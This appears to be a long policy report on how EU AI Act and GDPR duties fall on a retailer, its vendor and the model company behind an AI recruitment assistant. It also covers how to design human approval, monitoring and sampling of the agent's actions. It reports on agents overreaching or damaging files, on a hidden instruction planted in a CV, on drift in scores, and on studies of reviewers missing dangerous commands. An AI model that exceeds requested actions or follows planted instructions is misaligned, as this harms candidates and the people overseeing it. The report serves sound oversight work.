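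People disagree about how detailed these records need to be. In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, Henri Sirkkavaara argues that agents need a recorded decision for every consequential action, because a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to data theft. Remy Wehrung replies that the reason an organisation granted those permissions together matters more. These are only opinions, and Sirkkavaara is promoting an open-source tool that keeps such records. The original post also treats Article 14 as the deployer's duty, when it is the provider's.

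The retailer should probably do both, since neither takes much work. Software can easily record 1,200 actions a day, although nobody will read all 438,000 records from a year. A page justifying the combined permissions takes an afternoon to write, and writing it might have revealed the risk of the hidden instruction before the first CV arrived.

### When a party has a duty but no power

The row on logs is the clearest example. The retailer only has to keep the logs it controls, but it must monitor the assistant even if the vendor and the model company hold all the detailed traces. Teichmann accepts that a deployer using a closed model through an API can't realistically explain how the model works.

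The first remedy is to obtain access. Before relying on a promise in the contract, the retailer should choose one past application and ask the vendor to reconstruct it. The vendor may be unable to do this even if it is willing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that three common agent frameworks (LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen) recorded traces in varying detail, but none produced an audit trail good enough for Article 12. The frameworks could record which tool an agent used, but a useful trail would also show why the agent chose that tool or abandoned an earlier plan.

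If the vendor can't provide access, the retailer can limit the assistant to work that recruiters can check against documents they already have. The assistant might pick out the dates and qualifications in a CV without scoring the candidate. A recruiter can check those facts in a minute, so the assistant's hidden reasoning matters much less.

Replacing the vendor is slower and more expensive, and it helps only if the new vendor passes the same reconstruction test. Otherwise the retailer should not deploy the scoring function, though it could still use the assistant to arrange interviews.

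### When a party has power but no comparable duty

The maintainers of an open-source library can change what runs inside the assistant by publishing a new release, though they may not know the retailer uses it. CERRE (2025) describes the AI Act as a chain with three layers: model providers, system providers, and deployers or other operators. A plugin author often fits none of them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that companies providing the tools agents call while running fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories.

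Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers. This can't work when an agent picks its tools at runtime from a registry the provider has never reviewed, because the provider doesn't know in advance which suppliers it needs agreements with. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts makers of free and open-source tools from this requirement, and a recital only encourages tool suppliers to cooperate.

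There are good reasons to give volunteers lighter duties. Teichmann attributes the lighter duties for open-source models to the loss of control, because a maker can't supervise how people use a model that anyone can download. Teichmann also warns that too narrow an exemption could deter useful open-source work. The argument about control is convincing for a file that somebody has already downloaded, but it is much weaker for a plugin that updates automatically, because its author could still change every copy. The rules for models may have similar weaknesses. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* identifies possible loopholes for open-source models, non-commercial models and fine-tuning.

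The retailer can't give a volunteer a legal duty, but its vendor can take away much of the volunteer's power by pinning each library to a version the vendor has reviewed. That power then belongs to the vendor, which has a contract and legal duties.

Pinning won't work for the enrichment plugin because it is a remote service. The plugin's provider probably has duties under the GDPR, but none under the AI Act that match its influence on the scores. The retailer could limit that influence by showing the plugin's findings to the recruiter in a separate box and keeping them out of the text the model scores. It could also replace the plugin with a service that only confirms professional registrations. Removing the plugin may be the best choice, since the retailer's own staff added it and recruiters managed without it before.

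The retailer should leave a component out of the system if it could do something irreversible to a candidate that nobody at the retailer could foresee or stop. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude any email plugin that sends rejections without approval.

### Testing the conclusion on untraceable drift

The strongest conclusion of *AI Agents Under EU Law* concerns behavioural drift, a change in how an agent behaves while it is in use. The paper distinguishes three kinds:

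- Anticipated adaptation, such as choosing among documented tools, is not a substantial modification if the provider assessed it in advance.
- Continuous learning, where the model's weights change after release, may be one if the provider didn't plan for it.
- Emergent drift is the hardest to judge. An agent may build up memories or combine its tools in ways that nobody foresaw.

Suppose the assistant stores past decisions. Over several months it records recruiters turning down people with career gaps, and it starts to give such candidates lower scores, even though nobody has edited the model or the prompt.

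The paper concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently go on the EU market if its provider can't trace this kind of drift, because the provider can't show that the system still behaves as it did when assessed. To trace drift, the provider would need dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuous comparison with the original behaviour, automatic alerts, and a procedure for deciding when a change counts as a substantial modification.

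The word "currently" is wrong for recruitment because the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules. Before those amendments, the paper anticipated a delay but advised providers to plan for August 2026. A vendor that sells an untraceable recruitment agent today isn't yet breaching the requirements the paper relies on.

The argument is stronger for the period after that date, because the Act expects providers to demonstrate compliance and a vendor without records can't do so. It is less clear how much tracing is enough. The paper accepts that an agent needn't give identical outputs every time, and that providers needn't have completely solved the engineering problems. But it states that no published tools yet exist for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems. A strict reading would exclude almost every multi-agent recruitment product, including those with careful logs. The paper also notes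 that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents, so this is the paper's interpretation and not an official position.

The paper's argument is a good reason to prefer a fixed workflow for recruitment, even if it doesn't establish a ban. An agent that can use any of *k* tools at each of *n* steps has up to *kⁿ* possible routes. With the retailer's original three plugins and ten steps, there are up to 59,049. Adding the enrichment plugin raises the maximum to 1,048,576, far too many to test. If the vendor fixes the order of the tools, there is only one route. Fixing the order doesn't prevent drift in the scores, but it rules out unexpected combinations of tools and makes the remaining problems easier to trace.

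*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, cites research suggesting that the most important accountability mechanism is a saved copy of the system as it was when the harm occurred. The retailer could ask its vendor for the prompt, tools and memory in use on a particular day last month.

### Whether control or closeness should decide who is responsible

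People disagree about who should bear the duties in the table. One view is that they should fall to the party with the most control over the technology. Brown traces this reasoning to a 1916 case in which New York's highest court held that Buick could not sell a car without testing its component parts. Neither the buyer nor the local dealer had any real insight into how Buick made the car.

Brown applies the same reasoning to a recruitment tool much like the retailer's. A software firm adapts a large model for recruitment and sells the tool to employers. Brown would have the model's developer test the model for bias, since only the developer has the necessary access, and would put similar duties on the software firm. This is efficient because one correction by the developer helps every employer that uses the model. It also protects small businesses, which have neither the expertise to test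 a model nor the bargaining power to make a large supplier test it.

The other view favours oversight by the party closest to the people affected. A model company doesn't know that a store manager's career gap has a good explanation, and it can't hold back a rejection email. Even some strong supporters of duties for developers accept this. In a 2022 open letter that Brown quotes, European civil society groups warned that moving every obligation to the companies using AI would make the systems less safe, but still considered those companies best placed to provide human oversight.

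Teichmann tries to reconcile these views through four principles. Duties should go to whoever controls the relevant part of the system, can foresee the harm, benefits from the use and can act. Human oversight then falls to whoever can intervene in real time, typically the deployer. An employer should also foresee that a recruitment system might discriminate.

The principles are useful as questions, but they can point to different companies. When the model version changes, the model company has control, the vendor is best able to test the new version for recruitment, the retailer can best foresee the effect on its own applicants, and all three benefit. Teichmann claims that under this framework no party has tasks beyond its reach, but the row on logs shows that the law hasn't achieved this. Part of the case for the benefit principle is also out of date because it relies on the proposed AI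 Liability Directive, which the EU formally withdrew in October 2025.

The United States comes closer to the second view. In Teichmann's account, its laws in effect place primary responsibility on deployers, who then press their vendors for audits and compensation clauses. A national retailer might get these, but Brown's point about bargaining power suggests that a three-employee shop would not.

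It seems best to divide the work within each row, so that the party that controls a component has to fix it and the party closest to the candidates has to monitor how it affects them. However, each may wait for the other to act. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who consistently acknowledged harms but thought that addressing them was someone else's job, usually elsewhere in the supply chain. The retailer can reduce this risk by naming one of its own employees in every row, including those where another company holds the duty. For the changed model version, this could be the analyst who reads the morning's test results, who would also keep asking the vendor for an explanation until it gave one.

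## Obtaining the information and access that oversight needs from suppliers

The retailer's analyst can ask the vendor why the scores changed overnight, but the vendor may not know and may have no duty to find out. To supervise the assistant, the retailer's staff need six things from the companies that supply its parts:

- known failure modes, such as a tendency to drop candidates' explanations for career gaps;
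- notice of new versions and of routing, where software sends some requests to one model and some to another;
- logs detailed enough to reconstruct a single application;
- access for testing, without involving real candidates;
- prompt notice of security problems;
- a contact who can change or stop the component.

Routing is easy to overlook. A vendor might save money by routing short CVs to a cheaper model, so two candidates for the same job could get scores from different models on the same day.

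The AI Act gives the retailer a right to only some of this. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

| What the supervisor needs | Closest right for a deployer | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known failure modes | Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Faults the vendor hasn't looked for |
| Version and routing notices | Changes planned at the first assessment; frequency of updates (Art. 13) | The date of each change; unplanned changes |
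| Logs | An explanation of how to collect and read them (Art. 13) | Records that other companies hold |
| Test access | None | All of it |
| Security notices | Notice of corrective action if the system breaches the Act (Art. 20); notice of personal data breaches (GDPR) | Flaws that fall under neither |
| A contact who can act | The provider's contact details (Art. 13) | Anyone with the power to restore an old version |

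None of the AI Act rights in the table applies to recruitment systems yet, so for now the retailer's best legal tool is the GDPR. It requires the retailer's contract with the vendor, which is its data processor, to oblige the vendor to allow audits and to help with security, breach notices and data protection impact assessments. A tool that scores job candidates almost certainly needs such an assessment, and the retailer can't complete one without knowing what the assistant tends to get wrong.

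### What the instructions for use can and can't provide

Article 13 is the main source of information that a deployer can claim without negotiating. Besides the accuracy figures and oversight measures, the instructions must cover the system's expected lifetime and maintenance, including how often software updates come. When appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people, which would help the analyst who compares shortlisting rates.

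The weakness of Article 13 is that it describes a document that comes with a product. A vendor could write "we update the model about every three months" and arguably comply, but the analyst still wouldn't know which week the model changed. The instructions must also be correct and complete, so a vendor that discovers a new fault after the sale should presumably revise them. The Article sets no deadline for this and doesn't require the vendor to point out the changes.

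### What the model company owes the vendor

Article 53, which already applies, requires the model company to inform the vendor. This duty is also owed to companies that only intend to use the model, so a vendor can ask for the documentation before choosing a model. The documentation must be up to date, give the vendor a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable it to comply with the Act.

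The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, number of parameters, licence, maximum input size and some information about its training data. The list doesn't mention logs, advance notice of new versions or evaluation results. The model company must document its evaluation results, but only for the AI Office and national authorities, on request. A vendor might therefore learn the model's number of parameters but not how often it misreads a CV. The vendor's best argument for getting more information is the general requirement about limitations.

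Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply with this duty for models they released before 2 August 2025. Models under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and public information on their architecture and use, are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

### Written agreements with component suppliers

Article 25(4) covers more suppliers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tool, service, component or process it uses in that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's July amendments added AI models to the list by name, so no one can argue that a hosted model is just a service outside the rule.

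An ordinary deployer gets nothing directly from this. The agreement is between the vendor and its suppliers, so the retailer isn't a party to it, probably can't enforce it and may never see it. **Whatever the retailer wants from the same list, it has to obtain through its own contract with the vendor.**

Article 25(4) fits the CV-enrichment plugin badly because the enrichment company supplies the retailer, and the vendor may never have heard of it. Read literally, the article might require an agreement between the vendor and the enrichment company, even though they have no dealings with each other. If the plugin made the retailer a provider, the retailer would need the agreement itself. In either case, only the retailer is in a position to demand anything from the enrichment company, so it should negotiate with that company as carefully as it does with the vendor.

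The amendments also made "providers and operators" that breach Article 25(2) or 25(4) liable to the same maximum fines as a deployer that breaches Article 26. The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers and importers, but not a company that only sells a plugin. The vendor and the model company could therefore be easier to fine than the enrichment company.

The exemption for makers of free and open-source tools doesn't extend to general-purpose models. The maker of an open model may therefore owe the vendor no documentation under Article 53 but still formally owe it a written agreement under Article 25(4). It is hard to see how the two would make such an agreement when the vendor simply downloads the model.

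### If the retailer becomes the provider

Article 25(2) applies when a customer takes over the role of provider. The original provider must then cooperate closely with the new one. The July amendments added a list of what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is good enough to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

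This is very close to what a supervisor needs, and it is the only one of these provisions that expressly mentions access for testing. Slightly perversely, the retailer would gain this right only by changing the product enough to become its provider, and gaining the right would be a bad reason to take on a provider's duties.

The original provider can opt out if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The recruitment vendor can hardly use this opt-out, since its product is already high-risk. The seller of a general office assistant could use it, and if it did, a retailer that built a CV-screening tool on that assistant would have to carry out a conformity assessment without the seller's documentation or help. The retailer should check for such a statement before development starts.

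Trade secrets also limit cooperation. Article 25(5) preserves the need to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets when the original provider helps the new one. It doesn't mention Article 25(4), which covers component suppliers, but a recital makes a similar point about them. Neither text lets a supplier withhold everything by calling it confidential. For example, a model company can explain that its model tends to score short CVs too low without revealing the model's weights or source code.

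### How the duties fit together

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), published by CERRE in June, considers two arrangements for getting information from a distant supplier to the company that needs it. In a bilateral arrangement, the provider of the high-risk system makes a separate agreement with every supplier. In a sequential one, each company deals only with its direct suppliers, which obtain what they need from their own suppliers.

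The wording of Article 25(4) suggests the bilateral arrangement, but Schnurr prefers the sequential one because a provider can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify. Many vendors rent a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's maker. The same problem arises with tools that an agent picks at runtime, because the tools' owners may not know that a high-risk system is using the output.

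This seems right as a practical matter, but passing information along a chain is slow. Suppose a notice about a new model version goes from the model company to a cloud company, then to the vendor, then to the retailer. If each handover takes five working days, the retailer hears about the change three weeks late, after the assistant has scored about 8,400 applications. The Act also contains little on what companies further up the chain owe one another, so the chain depends on each having a suitable contract with the next.

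Schnurr proposes official guidance that would limit Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Under this proposal, suppliers could also exclude high-risk uses in their terms, although Article 25(4) itself has no such opt-out. The exclusion wouldn't protect a supplier that already had such a contract and evidently knew about and accepted the high-risk use. Companies such as Microsoft again gave CERRE support or input, and a narrow duty would suit large suppliers.

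The proposal would also weaken the rule on open models. Lawmakers deliberately kept general-purpose models out of the open-source exception. But a vendor that downloads one for a recruitment product usually has no contract with its maker covering that use, so under the narrow reading the maker would owe the vendor nothing.

The paper is more useful on what to ask for. A request under Article 25(4) is legitimate only if the provider needs the information for a specific duty under the Act, and a supplier can decline broad or speculative requests. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more the provider can reasonably ask about it. The retailer can use this approach when it writes to its vendor. "We monitor shortlisting rates and need the date of the last model change" is much harder to refuse than "Please send all technical information."

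Schnurr also distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted ("push") from information it provides on request ("pull"). Version and security notices have to be push, because nobody can ask about a change they haven't heard of. Information needed to reconstruct a particular application is naturally pull.

For highly sensitive information, such as details of a security weakness, the paper suggests that suppliers could report to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of to the provider. This could help show compliance, but it wouldn't help a recruiter who is looking at a false score. The paper suggests what suppliers might share under each of the Act's rules on risk management, data, accuracy, logs, monitoring and incidents. It leaves human oversight under Article 14 for later work, so a vendor still has no comparable list of what recruiters at its customers need to know.

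### How much model companies disclose

The best recent measurement of developer transparency is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found a mean score of 41, 17 points lower than in 2024. Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the average as 40, down from 58. They found companies most opaque about training data, training computation, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

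Some of the fall may come from a harder test, since the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several others. Scores also varied widely around the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 12 companies other than IBM averaged about 36.

Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored nothing for information about the model itself. The basic indicator combines several items, including the model's size and architecture, so a company could publish some information about its model and still score nothing. Annex XII requires model companies to give vendors some of the same items. The index measures mainly what companies publish, so a vendor with a contract and a legal right may learn more than the scores suggest.

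The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. These companies have since released newer models, so the index is a better guide to their habits than to any current product.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, a buyer may achieve more by choosing a different supplier than by arguing with a secretive one. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, which suggests that business customers can get more information if they ask.

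### Reading the model company's terms

The retailer may have no contract with the model company, but that company's terms still affect the retailer through the vendor. The acceptable use policy is part of the documentation that Article 53 requires, so the vendor should have a copy to share. Before signing, the retailer should read the terms on human review, version changes and liability.

A model company might permit hiring uses only if a person reviews each decision. If the vendor accepted that condition but the retailer sent rejections automatically, the model company could cut off the vendor's access, and the assistant would stop working. The condition also requires the recruiter to review decisions without providing any of the information needed to do it well.

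A promise to announce a model's retirement is much weaker than a promise to announce changes to a model still in service. The retailer needs both, because an unannounced change can shift its scores.

A disclaimer that outputs may be wrong can limit what the vendor recovers from the model company, but it can't remove duties that the law imposes. Schnurr reads Article 25(4) as mandatory once a supplier is within its scope, so the parties can decide how to cooperate but can't agree to avoid cooperating. The retailer should also compare any disclaimer in the vendor's own contract with the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. If the contract disclaims all accuracy, the retailer should ask the vendor which document it will commit to.

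### Six clauses for the retailer's contract

The following clauses would give the retailer most of what its supervisors need. The time limits are suggestions and don't come from the Act.

1. Known faults: before the contract starts, the vendor lists the assistant's known limitations and failure modes, including any it has learned about from the model company, and explains what a recruiter would see in each case. It adds new ones within ten working days of confirming them.
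2. Changes and routing: the vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, system prompt, orchestration layer or a plugin, and explains which applications go to which model. For urgent security fixes, it gives notice the same day. If the model company makes a change without warning, the vendor tells the retailer within one working day of finding out.
3. Logs: the vendor uses one reference number for each application across all its logs and exports them to the retailer every week. On request, it reconstructs any application within five working days, and it obtains the necessary records from its own suppliers before they delete them.
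4. Testing: the retailer may run its daily test of 50 invented CVs, free of charge, through the same version that scores real candidates. The tests may include planted instructions, and the results stay out of the applicant database.
5. Security: the vendor reports a compromise or serious flaw in any component within 24 hours of learning about it, even if it doesn't yet know whether the retailer's data leaked. The notice names the component, the affected versions and the dates.
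6. Contact and suspension: the vendor names a person and a deputy who can restore an earlier version or switch off a component within an hour while the assistant is running. The retailer may suspend use at any time without a penalty.

The clauses on changes and logs will be the hardest to get, because the vendor can't pass on what its own suppliers withhold. Schnurr notes that a provider using a model through an API typically has no access to the model company's logs. A vendor whose suppliers have made no matching promises may still sign the clauses, hoping that nobody asks for a reconstruction, so the retailer should ask to see those promises in the vendor's supply contracts, with prices redacted if necessary.

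The vendor may object to the cost of testing. Fifty test CVs a day would add 12.5% to the retailer's 400 applications, and the vendor probably pays the model company for each one. If the vendor refuses, 50 test CVs a week would add less than 2% and still catch large changes, though several days later.

The contract should also state what happens when the vendor can't keep a promise, as Schnurr recommends for agreements between providers and their suppliers. For example, if the vendor can't reconstruct an application within the agreed time, the contract could require it to switch off scoring and reduce the fee until it can. Recruiters are more likely to get their logs this way than through a right to sue for damages, which a retailer would rarely use over one missing record.

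The enrichment company should accept similar terms, particularly on changes and security. A bank or insurer would need further terms under DORA.

### When the supplier will not negotiate

A shop with three employees will probably have to accept the vendor's standard contract. That contract must still include the terms that the GDPR requires, because without them the vendor can't lawfully process candidates' data for the shop. The shop can also ask for the documents that the vendor already gives larger customers, which takes the vendor almost no effort. Several shops could send one list of questions through their trade association.

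Public information can provide some of what the contract lacks. Under the AI Act, the provider's entry for a recruitment system in the EU database must include electronic instructions for use, so a shop could compare several products before contacting any vendor. Schnurr also wants suppliers to publish general, non-sensitive information about their components and to make clear which versions it covers. If the model company publishes its version changes, someone at the shop can subscribe and learn of them without waiting for the vendor.

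If a vendor ignores its legal duties, the shop can complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85, which is open to anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. Article 89 separately lets companies that build a general-purpose model into their own systems complain about the model's provider. The vendor could use this right, but the shop normally couldn't. Neither complaint is likely to produce an answer in time to help a current applicant.

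The shop has more control over what it buys and how it uses it. If it pays monthly instead of signing a discounted three-year contract, it can leave when the vendor makes an unexplained change. It can also decline the scoring function. If the shop gets 20 applications a month, the owner can spend five minutes on each and read them all in an hour and forty minutes, without needing the vendor to explain any scores.

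## Deciding where people approve, monitor or stop the system

The retailer's recruiters have limited time for oversight, however good the supplier contract is. If they had to approve each of the assistant's 1,200 daily actions and spent two minutes on each, the work would take 40 hours a day, enough to occupy five people full time. Approving only the riskiest 5%, or 60 actions, would take two hours. The retailer therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval first, which ones somebody watches or checks later, and which ones the assistant can't take at all.

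### Why approving everything achieves so little

The two minutes are illustrative, and so are the rates of harm and error in this calculation. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a recruiter who reviews every action catches 70% of the harmful ones but wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. The share of rejections that are real catches is:

(0.0001 × 0.7) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.7 + 0.9999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.35%

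At 1,200 actions a day, the recruiter would wrongly reject about 24 sound actions daily and stop a harmful one roughly every 12 days. People who find that their rejections are almost always mistakes will probably reject fewer actions, and then the 70% will fall.

Now suppose the recruiter reviews only the riskiest 5% of actions, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. About one in 625 of the reviewed actions is then harmful, and the share of rejections that are correct rises to about 5%. The recruiter stops 56% of all harmful actions in two hours, compared with 70% in 40 hours when reviewing everything. If the lighter load lets the recruiter catch 90% of the harmful actions they see, the total rises to 72%, slightly more than with full review. If the 5% were chosen at random, the recruiter would stop only 3.5% of the harmful actions, so saving time this way is worthwhile only if the retailer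 sorts the actions well.

### Sorting the actions

The retailer can start from the inventory's column on what each component can do, and ask three questions about each action:

1. Reversibility: can somebody at the retailer undo it completely before it affects anyone?
2. Severity: what is the worst realistic result, and for how many people?
3. Exposure: could text that an outsider wrote have influenced the action?

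The answers point to one of four controls:

- A technical ban suits an action that could do serious, irreversible harm and that the job doesn't require.
- Prior approval suits an action that could do serious, irreversible harm but that the job does require.
- Monitoring suits an action that somebody can still stop or correct in time.
- Sampling afterwards suits an action with minor, reversible effects.

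An action moves up one level of oversight, from sampling to monitoring or from monitoring to approval, if the assistant has read text from outsiders before taking it. The assistant does nearly everything after reading a CV, so the retailer has to create exceptions deliberately. For example, it can send an acknowledgement email with fixed wording before the model reads anything.

Applied to the retailer's three original plugins, the questions give this result:

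| Plugin and action | Can the retailer undo it? | Worst realistic result | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database: write a score | Yes, until someone acts on it | A good candidate loses out | Monitoring |
| Database: open another applicant's file | Not once the data has left | A leak of private data | Ban |
| Database: delete a file | Only from a backup | A lost application | Ban |
| Email: tell a candidate the result | No | A wrong rejection | Prior approval |
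| Email: write to anyone else, or attach a file | No | A leak of private data | Ban |
| Calendar: add a fixed-wording entry for a recruiter | Yes | A wasted half-hour | Sampling |
| Calendar: invite somebody outside the retailer | No | A leak of private data | Ban |

The calendar plugin can send text to any address in an invitation, so an administrator who restricts only the email plugin would leave a second way for data to get out. The bans also break up the dangerous combination of permissions, and they take none of the recruiters' time.

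The row on results takes the most time to review. Approving 400 emails at two minutes each takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, compared with the two hours available, and two minutes may be too short for a real human decision under the GDPR. It makes more sense to move the approval point from the email to the decision. A recruiter reads the application and records a decision, and the assistant then sends a fixed-wording email that matches it. That email needs no separate approval, so the two hours can go to exceptions, such as emails in the model's own words. Reading the applications still takes about 33 hours a day. Sorting reduces the work of supervising actions but not the work of deciding about people, so moving the approval point won't help a retailer that bought the assistant to avoid making those decisions.

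Other organisations sort actions in similar ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions for the company's coding agent. Read-only tools run freely. Edits inside the user's project also run, because developers can review them through version control. Everything else, including web requests and commands, goes to an automated check with more than twenty rules on what to block, such as irreversible deletion and changes that weaken security.

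Recruiters may find it easier to sort the system's actions by consequence than by tool. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used four plain categories for people without a software background: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

### Making monitoring and sampling work

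A speed limit can give the person monitoring the system time to act. If the assistant sends one email a second and a recruiter needs five minutes to notice a problem and press "stop", 300 emails will already have gone out. A limit of one email a minute reduces that to five, and all 400 emails can still go out in under seven hours.

The software can also stop and hand over to a person, as the agent in Anthropic's design does after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The retailer could copy this, since a run of blocked actions is a fairly good sign that something is wrong with the assistant or the rules. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds that operators need the authority to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault.

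The checklist gives sampling 10% of logs as an example and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. For the retailer, 10% is 40 applications a day. If a fault affects 2% of applications, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one affected application is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Over five days it is about 98%. Sampling is therefore good at finding common faults within a week, provided the person reading the logs recognises them. It is almost useless for finding a single harmful action among 10,000, because a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing it.

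### How people review AI advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment very similar to the retailer's case. In it, 528 people screened CVs in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, the participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. The CVs were of similar quality and signalled race through names and memberships.

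People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had unbiased AI advice or none. When the simulated AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased advice even when they thought it was poor. No real jobs were at stake, so working recruiters may take more care, but some of them probably don't get much more time than the four minutes participants had for five CVs.

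Wrong advice can make even very experienced experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

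The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If a recruiter can approve a score with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, the retailer is in effect encouraging approval.

### How people review agents' actions

Most data on permission requests comes from software developers, who differ from recruiters but have used agents for longer. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

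These high approval rates don't prove that reviewers are careless, because a good reviewer also approves nearly everything when nearly every request is safe. The recruiter in the base-rate example approves about 98% of actions while catching 70% of the harmful ones.

Planting a dangerous command is a better test of human approval. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because this was a test environment, the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automated alternative. Even so, 13.6% is far below the illustrative 70%.

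Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites separate Anthropic research on agent autonomy, which found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same research that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them seem to have moved from approving to monitoring, which can be sensible when version control can undo a bad edit, but is much less so when the system sends rejection emails.

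Developers' own accounts fit this pattern. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many already roughly sort requests by risk.

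Switching off approval can lead to damaged files, though nobody knows how often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. The reports cover only accidents, so they can't show how many users did the same things without harm.

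People outside the software industry did better in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. This is probably close to the best case, because they had only 18 decisions to make, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. They also judged actions by how intrusive they sounded. Thirty allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 12 let the assistant read bank transactions.

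### The case that human oversight gives false assurance

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known version of this criticism before AI agents were common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable, which gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposed institutional oversight instead, in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

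The EDPS warns in its checklist that human oversight is no "silver bullet", and that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm shouldn't be in production. It also suggests that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were operating autonomously.

Defenders of human oversight usually reply that the policies Green criticised were badly designed and better arrangements would work. Each of their proposals has some evidence behind it, but some are much stronger than others.

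#### Fewer and better approval points

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests people think harder about a few broad decisions than about many narrow ones. But a developer may reject a plan as a matter of taste, and Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans were dangerous.

Yan's results are a warning against simply reducing the number of prompts. One group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for the four categories, which reduced prompts from 18 to about 11. This group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

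Repetition clearly hurt the testers' performance, which fell as prompts accumulated, but they caught only 17% even near the start of a session. A retailer with 1,200 actions a day needs fewer approval points, but that alone isn't enough.

#### Independent information for the reviewer

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the file contains the raw invoices, and the final request doesn't show that.

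| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

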